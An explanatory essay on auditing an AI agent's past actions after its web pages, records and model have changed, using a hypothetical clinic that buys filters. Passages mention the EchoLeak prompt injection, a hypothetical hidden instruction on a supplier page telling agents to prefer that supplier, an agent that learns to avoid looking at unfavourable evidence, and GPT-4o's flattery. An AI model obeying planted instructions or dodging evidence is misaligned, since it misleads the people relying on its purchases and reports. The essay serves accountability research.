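# Auditing an AI agent's past actions when its environment can no longer be recreated

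## What is lost when an agent's surroundings change?

An AI agent is a language model, together with the software around it, that pursues a task by using tools, for example to search the web, edit files, query a database or place an order. Auditing a past action means working out what the agent did, what led to it, and whether it was justified given the information the agent had. With an ordinary program, an auditor can often rerun it on the same input and see the output. But much of an agent's input consists of web pages, records and messages as they were on a particular day, and these belong to other people, who keep changing them.

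### The agent loop

The scaffold is the software around the model. It assembles the model's input, carries out the actions specified in the model's output and returns the results. The agent's environment is everything outside the agent that it can read or change, such as websites, files, databases and other people's services.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how model and scaffold work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold first sends the model a text containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a few facts about the machine, and the user's request. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to act or to look something up, such as "run this command and report the output". The scaffold carries out any tool call, appends the result to the text and sends the whole text back. This repeats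 until the model replies without a tool call. One user request could set off hundreds of rounds.

A model's context is the exact text and images it receives at one step. Apart from what it learned in training, this is all the information the model has at that step. Many models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act or answer.

A transcript is the ordered record of a run's contexts, reasoning, tool calls and results. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide it into the inputs the agent starts with, the loop it runs in and the outputs it ends with. They warn that because the inputs come from several parties, it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw, even in a test that researchers set up themselves. With Codex, for example, OpenAI's server fixes the order of the first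 few parts of the prompt and writes one of them, so a record on the user's machine may not match the text that the model received.

### Forty filters

A hypothetical clinic uses an agent to buy supplies. The clinic has told it to keep the shelves stocked and to buy from the cheapest approved supplier that has the goods. On 3 March the agent reads the clinic's inventory table and finds that filters are running low. It loads supplier A's page, which lists the filters at €28 each but marks them "out of stock", and then supplier B's page, which has them at €31. It orders 40 from B for €1,240.

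In May someone in the clinic's accounts department notices that the same filters would have cost €120 less from A and asks why the agent didn't buy them there. A's page now shows plenty of stock, and its sales office denies ever having run out. The inventory table now holds May's count, and the company that supplies the agent has moved it to a newer model. The evidence was lost in the ordinary course of business, without anyone hiding or tampering with it.

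### Five kinds of loss

The supplier's page is the most obvious loss, since A edits it whenever stock or prices change. There may also never have been a single version of the page to recover, because websites tailor what they show to a visitor's location, account or history. A's page could have shown "out of stock" to the clinic's agent and "in stock" to A's own staff on the same morning, in which case A's denial and the agent's account would both be true. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, want developers to keep a description of the information a site had available for personalisation. They point out that screenshots of the agent's browser won't always reveal it, because the user may have agreed to a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

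The clinic's own inventory table also loses its history. It holds one number per product, and every delivery and every filter taken off the shelf overwrites that number. By May the table no longer shows whether the clinic needed 40 filters on 3 March or already had plenty. Agents that keep notes between runs have the same problem with their memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, found that research on auditing them was sparse, at 88 works, and shallow. It concludes that an auditor can inspect only the current value, not the history behind an action, unless the system recorded at the time which stored items the action drew on. If the clinic's agent had a note that A delivers late, and someone has since deleted it, the reviewer would never learn of it, even though it may have affected the decision more than the stock notice did.

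The action under review can itself erase evidence. When B delivered, the clinic's count rose by 40, replacing the low number that had prompted the purchase. This problem is more pronounced with coding agents, because their main product is often the code they write or edit on the user's machine. A file the agent read at the start may have changed by the end, even if nobody else touched it. Ezell and colleagues would therefore have developers save a tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the agent uses it. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) likewise calls for recording the relevant state of the world at each decision point, but leaves open how often an agent should check for outside events that alter that state. For example, A may have restocked in the ten minutes between the page load and the order.

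The replaced model poses a different problem because the clinic never had a copy of it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents, nearly all of which rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. Of the 30, 24 came out or received major updates to their agentic features in 2024–2025. Upgrading the model may also change the prompt, as it does in Codex, which comes with instructions written for particular models. Some outside tool servers can also change which tools they offer during a conversation.

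Scaffolds change too, and their faults are hard to see from outside. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because it does not observe all the error messages. The clinic's scaffold could similarly have cut off A's page just above a line reading "more stock arriving today", but nobody can test that without the March version of the scaffold. Even full access doesn't guarantee an answer. After an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o overly flattering, OpenAI could only hypothesize that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together caused the problem.

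Finally, some data existed only in the run's working memory, or survived in a form that the clinic can't read. Codex passes the model's reasoning from step to step as a short summary plus an encrypted block, which OpenAI's servers can decrypt. When a conversation grows too long, Codex compacts it by replacing the accumulated context with a shorter list of items, one of which is also encrypted. If the clinic's agent worked like this and compacted its context after reading A's page, the model chose B using a condensed version of the page, which may have left out the words "out of stock".

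The provider may have deleted its copies by May. Ezell and colleagues reported that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, so it would keep those from a purchase on 3 March until 2 April. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store no data by default.

The last of these five losses is probably the most damaging, because the agent's context on 3 March contained both the stock count and A's page. A complete transcript would preserve both as the agent received them, whatever A and the clinic's staff did afterwards. It would not show what A's page displayed to anyone else, or how many filters were actually on the shelf.

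### Three questions for a reviewer

The accounts department's complaint raises three separate questions: what happened, why the agent did it, and whether it was justified. People often confuse the last two, but philosophers have good grounds for distinguishing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates motivating reasons, for which someone acts, from normative reasons, which favour the act. In its example, a chancellor introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason to introduce it, but a corrupt chancellor might do so to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company.

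The clinic could also have got the right filter for a bad reason. Perhaps A really was out of stock, but the model picked B because B's page carried hidden text telling agents to prefer B. Or A's page may have been wrong about the stock. In that case the agent acted sensibly on false information, and whether the purchase was justified depends on whether it is judged by the facts or by the information available at the time.

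A reviewer can ask why an agent acted as it did without assuming that it has a mind. "Why" can mean which parts of the context, and which features of the model and scaffold, produced the order, and whether the order would have been different without them. This is often the hardest thing to learn. In 2025 researchers reported EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by emailing hidden instructions. Ezell and colleagues found that the public advisories described what happened but omitted the information needed to show how and why the agent complied.

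*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) instead has the auditor determine what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. Compliance is easier to check than justification, but narrower. An agent could obey a rule to buy the cheapest filters in stock while ignoring plain signs that A's page was broken.

### What an ordinary log covers

Organisations have long kept logs of what their software does. The US standards agency NIST's catalogue of security controls, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), includes a control on the content of audit records, called AU-3. The version on Tarleton State University's *AU-3* page requires a record to establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome and the identity of anyone or anything associated with it. An entry for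 the filter purchase might read "order created, 3 March, 10:14, purchasing system, agent's account, accepted, supplier B". That is a sound audit record, but it doesn't mention supplier A.

So the log shows that the purchase took place but omits most of what happened around it. Even a log that lists every tool call can be incomplete. Nian and colleagues describe an entry that shows an agent queried a database but omits the query and the data returned. In their terms, the log covers the action, but nobody can recover it. Logs also commonly omit failed attempts. The purchase from B looks quite different if the agent first tried to order from A and the checkout returned an error, but a log of completed orders would be the same whether or not that happened.

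Nian and colleagues show that when a rule depends on a field that no relevant log entry contains, whether the agent complied is undecidable, however many events the log holds. "Buy from A unless A is out of stock" is such a rule if nobody logged A's stock status.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) makes a similar argument about authority. Janssen's bare action log records that an action occurred, when, and whether the system permitted it. Suppose the clinic's manager had allowed the agent to spend more than €1,200 at a time, then withdrew that permission on 1 March. The log would show an accepted order for €1,240. It would not show whether the permission was still valid when the order was accepted, because the system may not yet have registered the withdrawal. Janssen argues from constructed cases like this one and has planned, but not reported, a test of whether expert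 panels can answer such questions from bare logs. The logical point doesn't need the test, because a log can't settle a question whose answer depends on information the log doesn't contain.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to record much more, including the agent's inputs, the parameters and outputs of its tool calls, the plans it rejected, and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. An entry with these details would at least mention supplier A.

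### Running the agent again

Because the log contains so little, a reviewer may give the agent the same instructions again in May. The agent reads the inventory table, finds enough filters and buys nothing. The reviewer then enters a low filter count by hand and tries again. This time the agent loads A's page, sees filters in stock at €28 and orders from A. This shows only that the agent in May buys from A when A's page shows stock. It doesn't prove that the agent made a mistake in March.

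*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) explains why re-running an agent rarely reproduces the original run. The model's output varies even on identical input, the tools read outside data that has since changed, and retries can alter how many times a step runs. The May run is therefore a new event and isn't evidence of which pages the agent loaded in March. It also doesn't show why the agent chose B, because the model, the page and the table have all changed and the reviewer can't attribute the different result to any one of them. Whether the purchase was justified depends on the information available on 3 March, and the May run contains none of it.

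If the new agent also chose B, the match would be no better as evidence, because the newer model might give more weight to B's delivery times. A live re-run could also place a real order for another 40 filters and, in doing so, overwrite more of the records the reviewer needs.

Ezell and colleagues think investigators will sometimes have to re-simulate an incident, which would require the complete inputs to the model, the same model version and the same runtime environment. In May the clinic has, at best, the inputs, and only if someone kept the transcript.

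## By what standard should a past decision be judged?

Suppose the clinic did keep the transcript, so a reviewer can read what the agent read on 3 March. The reviewer still needs a standard for judging the order.

One possible standard is whether the order turned out well. It wasted €120 if A had filters all along, but kept the clinic from running short if A really was out. Another is whether the clinic permitted the order. If the manager had capped orders at €1,200, an order for €1,240 broke the cap, however sensible it was. But an order can pass both tests and still be a poor decision. If A's page had shown plenty of stock, buying from B would have been a mistake, even if a flood closed A's warehouse the next day and the order turned out well by luck.

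From here on, a decision counts as justified if it was reasonable given the information the agent had received, the authority it had, and what it could easily have checked when it acted. A's denial in May can help establish what A's page showed in March, but it can't otherwise count against the agent. The information the agent had received includes everything in its context, whether or not the model made good use of it, so misreading a clear stock notice doesn't excuse the agent.

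### What a check is worth

Whether a choice was reasonable depends on what was at stake. Suppose that running out of filters would cost the clinic €2,000 in cancelled appointments. The extra costs, compared with a successful order from A, are then:

| | A has stock | A is out |
|---|---|---|
| Order from A | €0 | €2,000 |
| Order from B | €120 | €120 |

Let *p* be the chance that A is out of stock, given the agent's information. Ordering from A has an expected cost of €2,000 × *p*, and ordering from B costs €120, so B is the better choice whenever *p* is above 120/2,000, or 6%. If "out of stock" notices like A's are right nine times in ten, *p* is 90% and the expected cost of ordering from A is €1,800. B would still have been the right choice even if the agent had been badly wrong about how reliable the notice was.

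Assuming the enquiry would have produced the right answer, contacting A first had a 10% chance of revealing that A had stock, which would have saved €120. The enquiry was therefore worth €12 on average, and the agent was at fault for skipping it only if it would have cost less than that, counting staff time and any delay.

A perfect check is worth €120 × (1 − *p*) when *p* is above 6%. Below 6%, the agent would otherwise order from A, so the check saves €1,880 whenever it shows that A is out, and is worth €1,880 × *p*. Its value peaks at about €113 when *p* is exactly 6%, where the two suppliers have the same expected cost.

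Real checks are imperfect, and even a small error rate can make a check useless. Suppose A's sales office gives the right answer 95% of the time, whether or not A has stock. If it says "in stock", the chance that A is out falls from 90% to about 32%. That is still far above 6%, so the agent should buy from B anyway, and the enquiry was worth nothing. The enquiry could change the decision only if the sales office were wrong less than about 0.7% of the time.

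People tend to approve of such useless checks. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 41 students a case in which a woman had a 5% chance of cancer. She and her physician had agreed not to treat it immediately unless the chance was at least 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but give a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients, so even a positive result would raise the chance to only about 17%. The students rated the physician's decision on a scale from −30 to 30. Their ratings averaged 11 for ordering the X-ray when the woman turned out to have cancer and 17 when she didn't, compared with −9 and −1 for skipping it. A reviewer with the same instinct would fault the clinic's agent for not contacting A, even when the answer couldn't have changed the order.

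### How knowing the outcome changes the verdict

The 90% in this calculation is an estimate, and by May the reviewer has heard A's sales office deny ever having run out. In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) define hindsight bias as the tendency to think, once an event has happened, that it was easier to foresee than it seemed at the time. Outcome bias is the separate error of judging a decision by its result even when nobody disputes what the odds were.

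*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiments on hindsight. Students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas, each with four possible outcomes. One group wasn't told which outcome had occurred, and four other groups were each told that a different one had. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they believed it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. When Fischhoff asked other students to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, the gap was still 9.2 points.

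A shift of that size would lower the reviewer's estimate that A was out from 90% to about 79%, which is too little to change whether B was the right choice. But it would double the apparent value of contacting A, from €12 to about €25. If contacting A would have cost €15, a reasonable decision not to do it would now look negligent.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts the students thought important. Those who read that the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after early defeats. Someone reading an agent's transcript may likewise give too much weight to a small sign that A's page was out of date, though it was one detail among hundreds at the time.

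Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's result have had mixed success. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, from 2021, tested 890 people and found an average difference of 0.60 standard deviations. In one of the failures, Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. When they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was only 0.12 standard deviations. The other failure has a similar title and a nearly identical summary, so it may rest on the same data. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, had earlier combined 122 studies and also judged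 the effect small. Hindsight bias is probably real, but a reviewer shouldn't assume it is as large as Fischhoff found.

The evidence for outcome bias is stronger. Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that 8% of patients don't survive. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died, although they knew the odds in both versions. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated this case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The effect was large, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, and was still 0.64 among participants who said that outcomes shouldn't count.

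Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments is closer to the clinic's complaint, which is about how the option not taken would have turned out. In it, a man chose a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300. On the scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice 15.1 when they learned that the gamble would have paid nothing, and 9.3 when they learned that it would have paid $300.

Even experienced professionals can let an outcome affect how they judge the decision that led to it. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which a patient was harmed. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, identical except that a temporary injury became permanent or a permanent one temporary. Making the injury permanent cut the share of "appropriate care" ratings by 31 percentage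 points, and making it temporary raised the share by 28. The reviewers had no explicit standard and relied on their own sense of reasonable practice, as someone reviewing an agent's order might.

Outcomes can still be relevant. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result can be fair evidence about information that the decision-maker had and the reviewer lacks. If the clinic had kept no transcript, A's denial would be some reason to suspect that its page had shown stock on 3 March. Because the transcript preserves the page, the denial adds no evidence about what the page showed.

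### Keeping the outcome from the reviewer

The most direct way to prevent hindsight bias is to withhold the outcome from the reviewer. GreaterWrong's *Hindsight bias*, a page on a mirror of the forum LessWrong, summarises a 1995 experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski on whether a city should have taken precautions against a flood. Participants were told that precautions were required if the chance of a flood was above 10%. Of those who knew only what the city had known, 76% thought precautions unnecessary. Of those who learned that the flood had happened, 57% found the city negligent. A third group learned of the flood and was also warned about hindsight bias, but the warning had almost no effect, and 56% still found the city negligent.

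Hiding the outcome from a reviewer is difficult in practice, because a reviewer usually receives a case after something has gone wrong. Baron and Hershey observe that people rarely set up inquiries into decisions that turned out well. The clinic could remove the complaint from the file and mix the filter order in with a dozen orders that nobody has questioned.

It may help to direct the attention of a reviewer who already knows the outcome to what the decision-maker was looking at. An article reposted by TherapyToronto, a therapy website, describes an experiment in which evaluators estimated how well an earlier group had done at an on-screen task. The evaluators showed less hindsight bias when dots marked where the earlier group had looked. Similarly, a reviewer could go through an agent's transcript one step at a time, writing down what they would do before seeing what the agent did.

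According to another article on TherapyToronto, Roese and Vohs suggest deliberately considering the opposite outcome, which may work in some cases. *Metacognitive Experiences and Human Judgment* reports that hindsight bias varies with how easily alternative outcomes come to mind, so the exercise may do little for a reviewer who struggles to think of any. For physician peer review, Credentialing Resource Center's *Reduce outcome bias through focused reviewer questions* recommends giving reviewers specific questions about the care provided. For the clinic, one such question might be "Did A's page give any sign that the stock notice was old?", which at least gives the reviewer something to look for in the transcript. The Colorado Division of Probation Services (2019) simply advises its case reviewers to consider the information known at the time. That is the right standard, but Fischhoff's students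 couldn't follow a similar instruction.

### Review on the record

US courts review government agencies' decisions long after the event and have developed rules about which reasons and evidence count. A central rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). A company's managers had bought some of its preferred shares while the Commission was considering plans to reorganise it. The Commission refused to let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company, as other shareholders could, saying it was applying principles the courts had already established. The Supreme Court found that the courts had established no such principle. The Commission then argued that its long experience of reorganisations supported the order, but the Court rejected this defence because the Commission hadn't relied on that experience when it made the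 order.

The rule doesn't prevent an agency from deciding again. The Commission reconsidered the case, reached the same result for new reasons, and won when the dispute returned to the U.S. Supreme Court in 1947.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Overton Park* decision of 1971 extended the principle to evidence. The Secretary of Transportation had approved a motorway through a park in Memphis without stating his reasons, and the lower courts had relied on statements officials wrote for the lawsuit. The Supreme Court dismissed these as after-the-fact rationalisations and ordered a new review based on the full record the Secretary had before him when he decided. The reviewing court had to determine whether he had acted within his authority, considered the relevant factors without a clear error of judgement, and followed the required procedure. It could not replace his choice of route with its own.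 If the record didn't reveal his reasons, the court could require officials to explain them, but it had to treat these later explanations critically.

In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the US Supreme Court held that an agency defending a past decision may elaborate on its original reasons but may not add new ones. In 2017 the department had ended DACA, a programme that gave protection from deportation and permission to work to about 700,000 people who had come to the US as children. The only reason it gave was that the programme was illegal. Nine months later a new secretary defended the decision with further reasons, including a preference for leaving the matter to legislation. The Court said that allowing new reasons would force litigants and courts "to chase a moving target".

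By the same rule, nobody in May could defend the clinic's order by pointing to B's faster delivery unless the record from March showed that the agent had considered it. This rule is stricter than the definition of a justified decision given above, which requires only that the agent's information supported the order. Suppose the agent's recorded reasoning cites a hidden instruction on B's page to prefer B, and never mentions that A was out of stock. The order is then supported by the agent's information but not by its stated reason. The *Chenery* opinion notes that appeal courts apply the more lenient test to lower courts, upholding a correct result even if the lower court gave the wrong reason for it. The lenient test is enough to decide whether the clinic has grounds to complain about the €120. To decide whether the agent should go on buying supplies, the clinic also needs to know its reasoning,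 because an agent that obeys hidden instructions will sooner or later obey one when A has stock.

Company law is more forgiving than either. Under the business judgment rule, US courts presume that a company's directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. They don't hold directors liable merely because a decision lost money. Directors can lose this protection by failing to inform themselves, as in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), where Delaware's Supreme Court ruled against the directors of Trans Union. They had approved the company's sale after a two-hour meeting, relying largely on a 20-minute oral presentation.

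The rule exists partly because fear of lawsuits could make directors too cautious. Harsh reviews could similarly lead developers to build agents that ask permission for every order. But the rule also presumes that the decision-maker was well informed. Such a presumption is useful mainly when the facts are hard to establish, and a clinic with a full transcript can check what information its agent had. The clinic would do better to adopt only the rule's tolerance for losses.

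### An agent that avoids looking

Judging a decision by the information the agent had seems to reward ignorance. An agent chooses which pages to load, which search terms to use and when to stop, so it could avoid a page that would count against the purchase it was about to make. An agent trained to finish quickly might do this unintentionally, by learning to look at less.

An auditor should treat not looking as a decision, and judge it on what the agent knew just before. Suppose the agent had never opened A's page, and that A is out of filters 5% of the time. Without looking, its best choice would have been to order from A, at an expected cost of €100. If the page were always accurate, opening it would have cut the expected cost to €6, from a 5% chance of paying B's extra €120. Opening the page would therefore have saved an expected €94, for almost no cost. An agent that skipped it and bought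 from B would have made an unjustified decision, even if A turned out to be out of stock.

Courts impose a similar duty of inquiry on government agencies. In the DACA case, the department never considered keeping the protection from deportation while ending the work permits and other benefits. The Supreme Court held that this omission alone made the decision unlawful, though it added that agencies need not explore "every alternative device and thought conceivable by the mind of man". In *Overton Park*, it noted that Congress had expected the Secretary to look beyond the information that state and local officials supplied. An AI agent shouldn't rely on one supplier's account of a rival's stock when it can easily check the rival's own page.

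Applying this duty requires sound estimates of the probabilities involved. If the reviewer relied on the agent's stated confidence, the agent could excuse any omission by claiming to be 99.9% sure. The reviewer should instead estimate the chance from the evidence the agent had, such as how often A's notices had been wrong before.

Judging each order separately can also hide a fault. A check worth €12 per order may not be worth making once, but over a hundred such orders a year it would be worth €1,200. If A offered reliable live stock data for €500 a year, not subscribing would be a mistake. The clinic or the company that supplies the agent would be responsible for that mistake, and each of the hundred orders could still be justified.

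### Where justification makes no difference

Some rules hold people responsible for the outcome of a decision, however reasonable the decision was. Lawyers call this strict liability. In US law, a company that blasts rock must generally pay for the damage it causes, however careful it was. A manufacturer is generally liable for injuries caused by a manufacturing defect, even if it took every reasonable precaution.

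A contract can have the same effect. Suppose the company that provides the agent had promised to refund the difference whenever the agent missed a cheaper approved supplier with stock. The clinic would then get its €120 back if A had filters on 3 March, whatever A's page had shown. The clinic's own instruction can be read just as strictly, since it told the agent to buy from the cheapest approved supplier that has the goods, which may not be the cheapest that appears to have them.

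Such a promise would remove any advantage in not looking, because the supplier would have to pay regardless of what the agent knew. The supplier would probably charge more, since it would also be paying for errors on other companies' web pages. And the refund wouldn't help the clinic decide whether to change how the agent buys filters, because the clinic would get the same refund whether the order was sensible or careless.

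## How can a reviewer establish what a website showed the agent?

According to its transcript, the clinic's agent bought from B because A's page read "out of stock". A says it never ran out. A full transcript establishes what text the model received, but any of the several pieces of software that handled the text after it left A's server could have changed it. The clinic may also have much less than a full transcript, perhaps only a line recording that the agent opened A's address at 10:05.

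### From A's server to the model

When the agent's browser opens A's page, A's server sends an HTTP response. This consists of a status code (200 for success, 404 for a missing page), headers with details such as the date, and a body, which is usually the page's HTML. A saved response is good evidence of what the server sent. On many shop sites, though, the HTML contains only the layout, and a script then fetches the stock level from a separate address. The first response might contain only a placeholder such as "checking availability".

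To preserve the stock notice, a recorder has to save every response the page triggered, including failed ones. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer-support agent that gives generic advice whenever a request limit stops it from looking up a customer's orders. A's stock service could have rejected a lookup from the clinic's agent for the same reason, and a carelessly written script might display any failed lookup as "out of stock".

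The browser next runs the page's scripts and builds the DOM, its internal model of the page as a tree of headings, buttons and text. Style rules determine which parts of the tree appear on screen. A shop may put both "in stock" and "out of stock" in the code of every product page and hide whichever doesn't apply. A saved DOM would then contain both notices, and a reviewer would need the style rules or a screenshot to tell which one was visible.

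Agents differ in how they read the finished page. Some receive a screenshot, which preserves layout and colour but often shows only the part of the page inside the browser window. The model's provider may also shrink a large image, making small print illegible to the model even though it is legible in the clinic's saved file. Other agents receive the accessibility tree, a structured description of the page that browsers produce for screen-reading software. It would list an "Add to basket" button and mark it as disabled, but would leave out a red dot next to the price if A's designers had never given the dot a text label.

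Many scaffolds convert the page to plain text, dropping menus and adverts and cutting the text off at a maximum length. Some have a second, cheaper model summarise the page and give the agent only the summary. A crude converter ignores style rules, so a hidden "out of stock" label can appear as ordinary text.

The copy of the context is the most important one for judging the agent, because only it shows what the model received. If the context contained "out of stock" because the converter had picked up a hidden label, the agent was still justified in ordering from B. But the scaffold would be at fault, A's denial would be honest, and the next order would go wrong in the same way. The clinic could discover this only by comparing the context with an earlier capture. If it can keep only two copies, it should keep the server's responses and the context.

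### Recording the visit

Web archives usually store server responses in WARC files, a format that became an international standard in 2009. The Library of Congress' *WARC, Web ARChive file format* describes a WARC file as a series of records, each with a header giving its date, type and length. Among the eight record types, a "request" record holds what the browser asked for, a "response" record holds what came back, and a "revisit" record briefly notes that the content duplicates an earlier capture. *The stack*, an introduction to the format by the web-archiving service Archive-It, says the file includes the full content of each response.

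A WARC file of the agent's visit would contain A's page, the separate reply with the stock level, and the cookies the browser sent. The cookies could reveal which customer account A's server was responding to. The clinic could create the file by routing the agent's traffic through a proxy, a program between the browser and the web that copies whatever passes through it. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) uses a proxy this way to capture agents' traffic for later replay.

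A proxy doesn't record anything the browser loads from its own cache. If the browser had kept a copy of A's page from 1 March and reused it, no request for the page would have reached the proxy on 3 March. Neasbitt (2015), in a thesis on investigating web attacks, tested how well activity inside a browser can be reconstructed from recorded traffic. A program called ClickMiner replayed the traffic and correctly reconstructed about 82% to 90% of users' interactions with pages. It missed some interactions because pages were cached, and others because search sites built their results while the user was still typing.

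The thesis also presents WebCapsule, which Neasbitt and colleagues built to record from inside the browser. WebCapsule surrounds Blink, the part of Chrome that turns code into a visible page, and logs everything that enters it. This includes mouse and keyboard input, the time of day, random numbers, and every response to a request, whether from the web or the browser's cache. At each click or press of Enter, WebCapsule also saves the DOM before any script can react. An investigator can later replay the session by feeding the log to an offline browser.

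The researchers measured the overhead of recording on eight popular sites on a Linux desktop and eight on an Android tablet. Recording added less than 17% to the time spent processing user input on Linux and less than 9% on Android, or a few milliseconds per action. It added less than 2% to the time taken by calls for system information, such as the current time, and less than 4% to network requests. The logs grew by an average of 37.3 kilobytes a second, or about 134 megabytes an hour. Web pages have grown since 2015, so an agent's logs would probably be larger now.

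To test the replays, six people visited 112 live phishing pages, which imitate banks and other services to steal passwords, and typed in made-up details. In 106 of the 112 sessions, the replay went through the same sequence of pages as the original. In 100, every click landed on the right part of the page. When WebCapsule can't match a request to a recorded one, it looks for the closest request from the same script, and if it finds none, it returns an empty response. On A's page, an empty response to the stock lookup could make the replay show a notice the agent never saw.

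*WebRR* (Allen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a failed replay by another tool, WebCapsule. A malicious page sent status messages to its server whenever the browser was idle, and fetched its harmful content from the same address. The browser sent fewer status messages during the replay than in the original session, so WebCapsule answered the request for the harmful content with a reply to one of the status messages. An investigator could have concluded that no attack had occurred. WebRR avoids this by splitting the page's scripts into small units and replaying them in their original order. It slowed browsing by 3.44% on average.

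Whichever tool the clinic used, a reviewer should read the recorded reply about A's stock as well as watch the replay. Neither tool records what the scaffold did to the page afterwards, so the clinic would still need the context. The tools' logs would also contain passwords and card numbers. Neasbitt and Allen and colleagues both suggest encrypting different parts of the logs with different keys, so that an investigator can open only the relevant part.

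### When nobody saved the page

If the clinic recorded nothing, a public archive may have a copy of A's page. Most research on how the web changes covers pages that have vanished altogether. Pew Research Center (2024), in *When Online Content Disappears*, found that 38% of pages from 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later. When Pew followed a sample of tweets from spring 2023 for three months, nearly one in five disappeared from public view, so a reviewer may be unable to find a tweet that an agent acted on only a few months earlier. In 60% of those cases the whole account had gone private or disappeared, and in the rest the account holder had deleted the tweet.

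Such estimates depend heavily on which pages researchers sample. Garg, Alam and colleagues (2024), in *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral*, point out that the marketing company Ahrefs found 66% of links from 2013 dead, nearly double Pew's figure. Studies that check only whether addresses work also miss what happened to A's page, which still exists but has different content. *Pew Research on Link Rot* (DSHR's Blog, 2024) calls this content drift, as opposed to link rot, where the address stops working.

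Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) reports that the Wayback Machine, the best-known public archive, had saved about 72% of the pages in Pew's sample, including 16% that had disappeared from the live web. Saving those reduced the share of pages that nobody could reach from about one in four to one in ten. Another 18% were still online but had no copy in the Wayback Machine. The researchers relied on status codes and didn't look at the pages' contents.

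The 72% is also far too high as an estimate of the chance that an archive captured a page on a particular morning, because it includes every page captured even once. If an archive captures A's page every 30 days, at times unrelated to the clinic's purchases, the chance that a capture falls on 3 March is about 3%.

Web archives' coverage of some kinds of site is getting worse. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) cites Nieman Lab's finding that more than 340 US local news sites limit the Archive's access. *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and USA Today Co. had already done so, fearing that AI companies would take their articles from the Archive as training data. A supplier might also block archives, for instance to make it harder for rivals to track its prices.

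The clinic would be more likely to have a useful copy if the agent asked an archive to save any public page that affects a purchase. A copy made a few minutes after the agent's visit would be far more useful than one made at a random time that month.

*HTTP Framework for Time-Based Access to Resource States* (Van de Sompel, Nelson and Sanderson, 2013) defines Memento, an extension of HTTP, the web's request protocol, that a reviewer can use to find captures by date. The reviewer's software sends the target date to a service called a TimeGate, which has records of at least some of the page's earlier versions. The TimeGate picks one and redirects the software to it, and the archive returns that version with a header giving its date. The reviewer can also request a TimeMap, which lists all the versions a server has on record.

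Each TimeGate has its own rule for choosing a version, such as taking the one nearest in time. A request for 3 March could therefore return a page from 5 March, which the agent couldn't have seen. A reviewer can more safely start with the TimeMap and look at the captures on either side of 3 March. If copies from 27 February and 5 March both show "out of stock", the notice was probably there on 3 March despite A's denial, although A could have restocked and sold out again in between. If the February copy shows "in stock" and the March copy "out of stock", the reviewer knows only that the notice changed sometime in those six days.

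### Archived pages that mix dates

The date on an archived page usually applies only to its main HTML file. The archive collects images, scripts and data files separately. *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence* (Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel, 2014) found parts that dated from several years before or after the page they appeared in. *Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented* (Ainsworth et al., 2015) found that at most 38.7% of the archived pages it examined were temporally coherent, meaning that every part displayed existed in that form when the archive captured the main file. At most 17.9% were both coherent and complete. Filling the gaps from other archives made pages slightly more complete but less coherent.

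An archived copy of A's page could therefore show plenty of filters because it combined the layout from 3 March with a stock file from 20 April, and a reader would not see the mismatch on the page.

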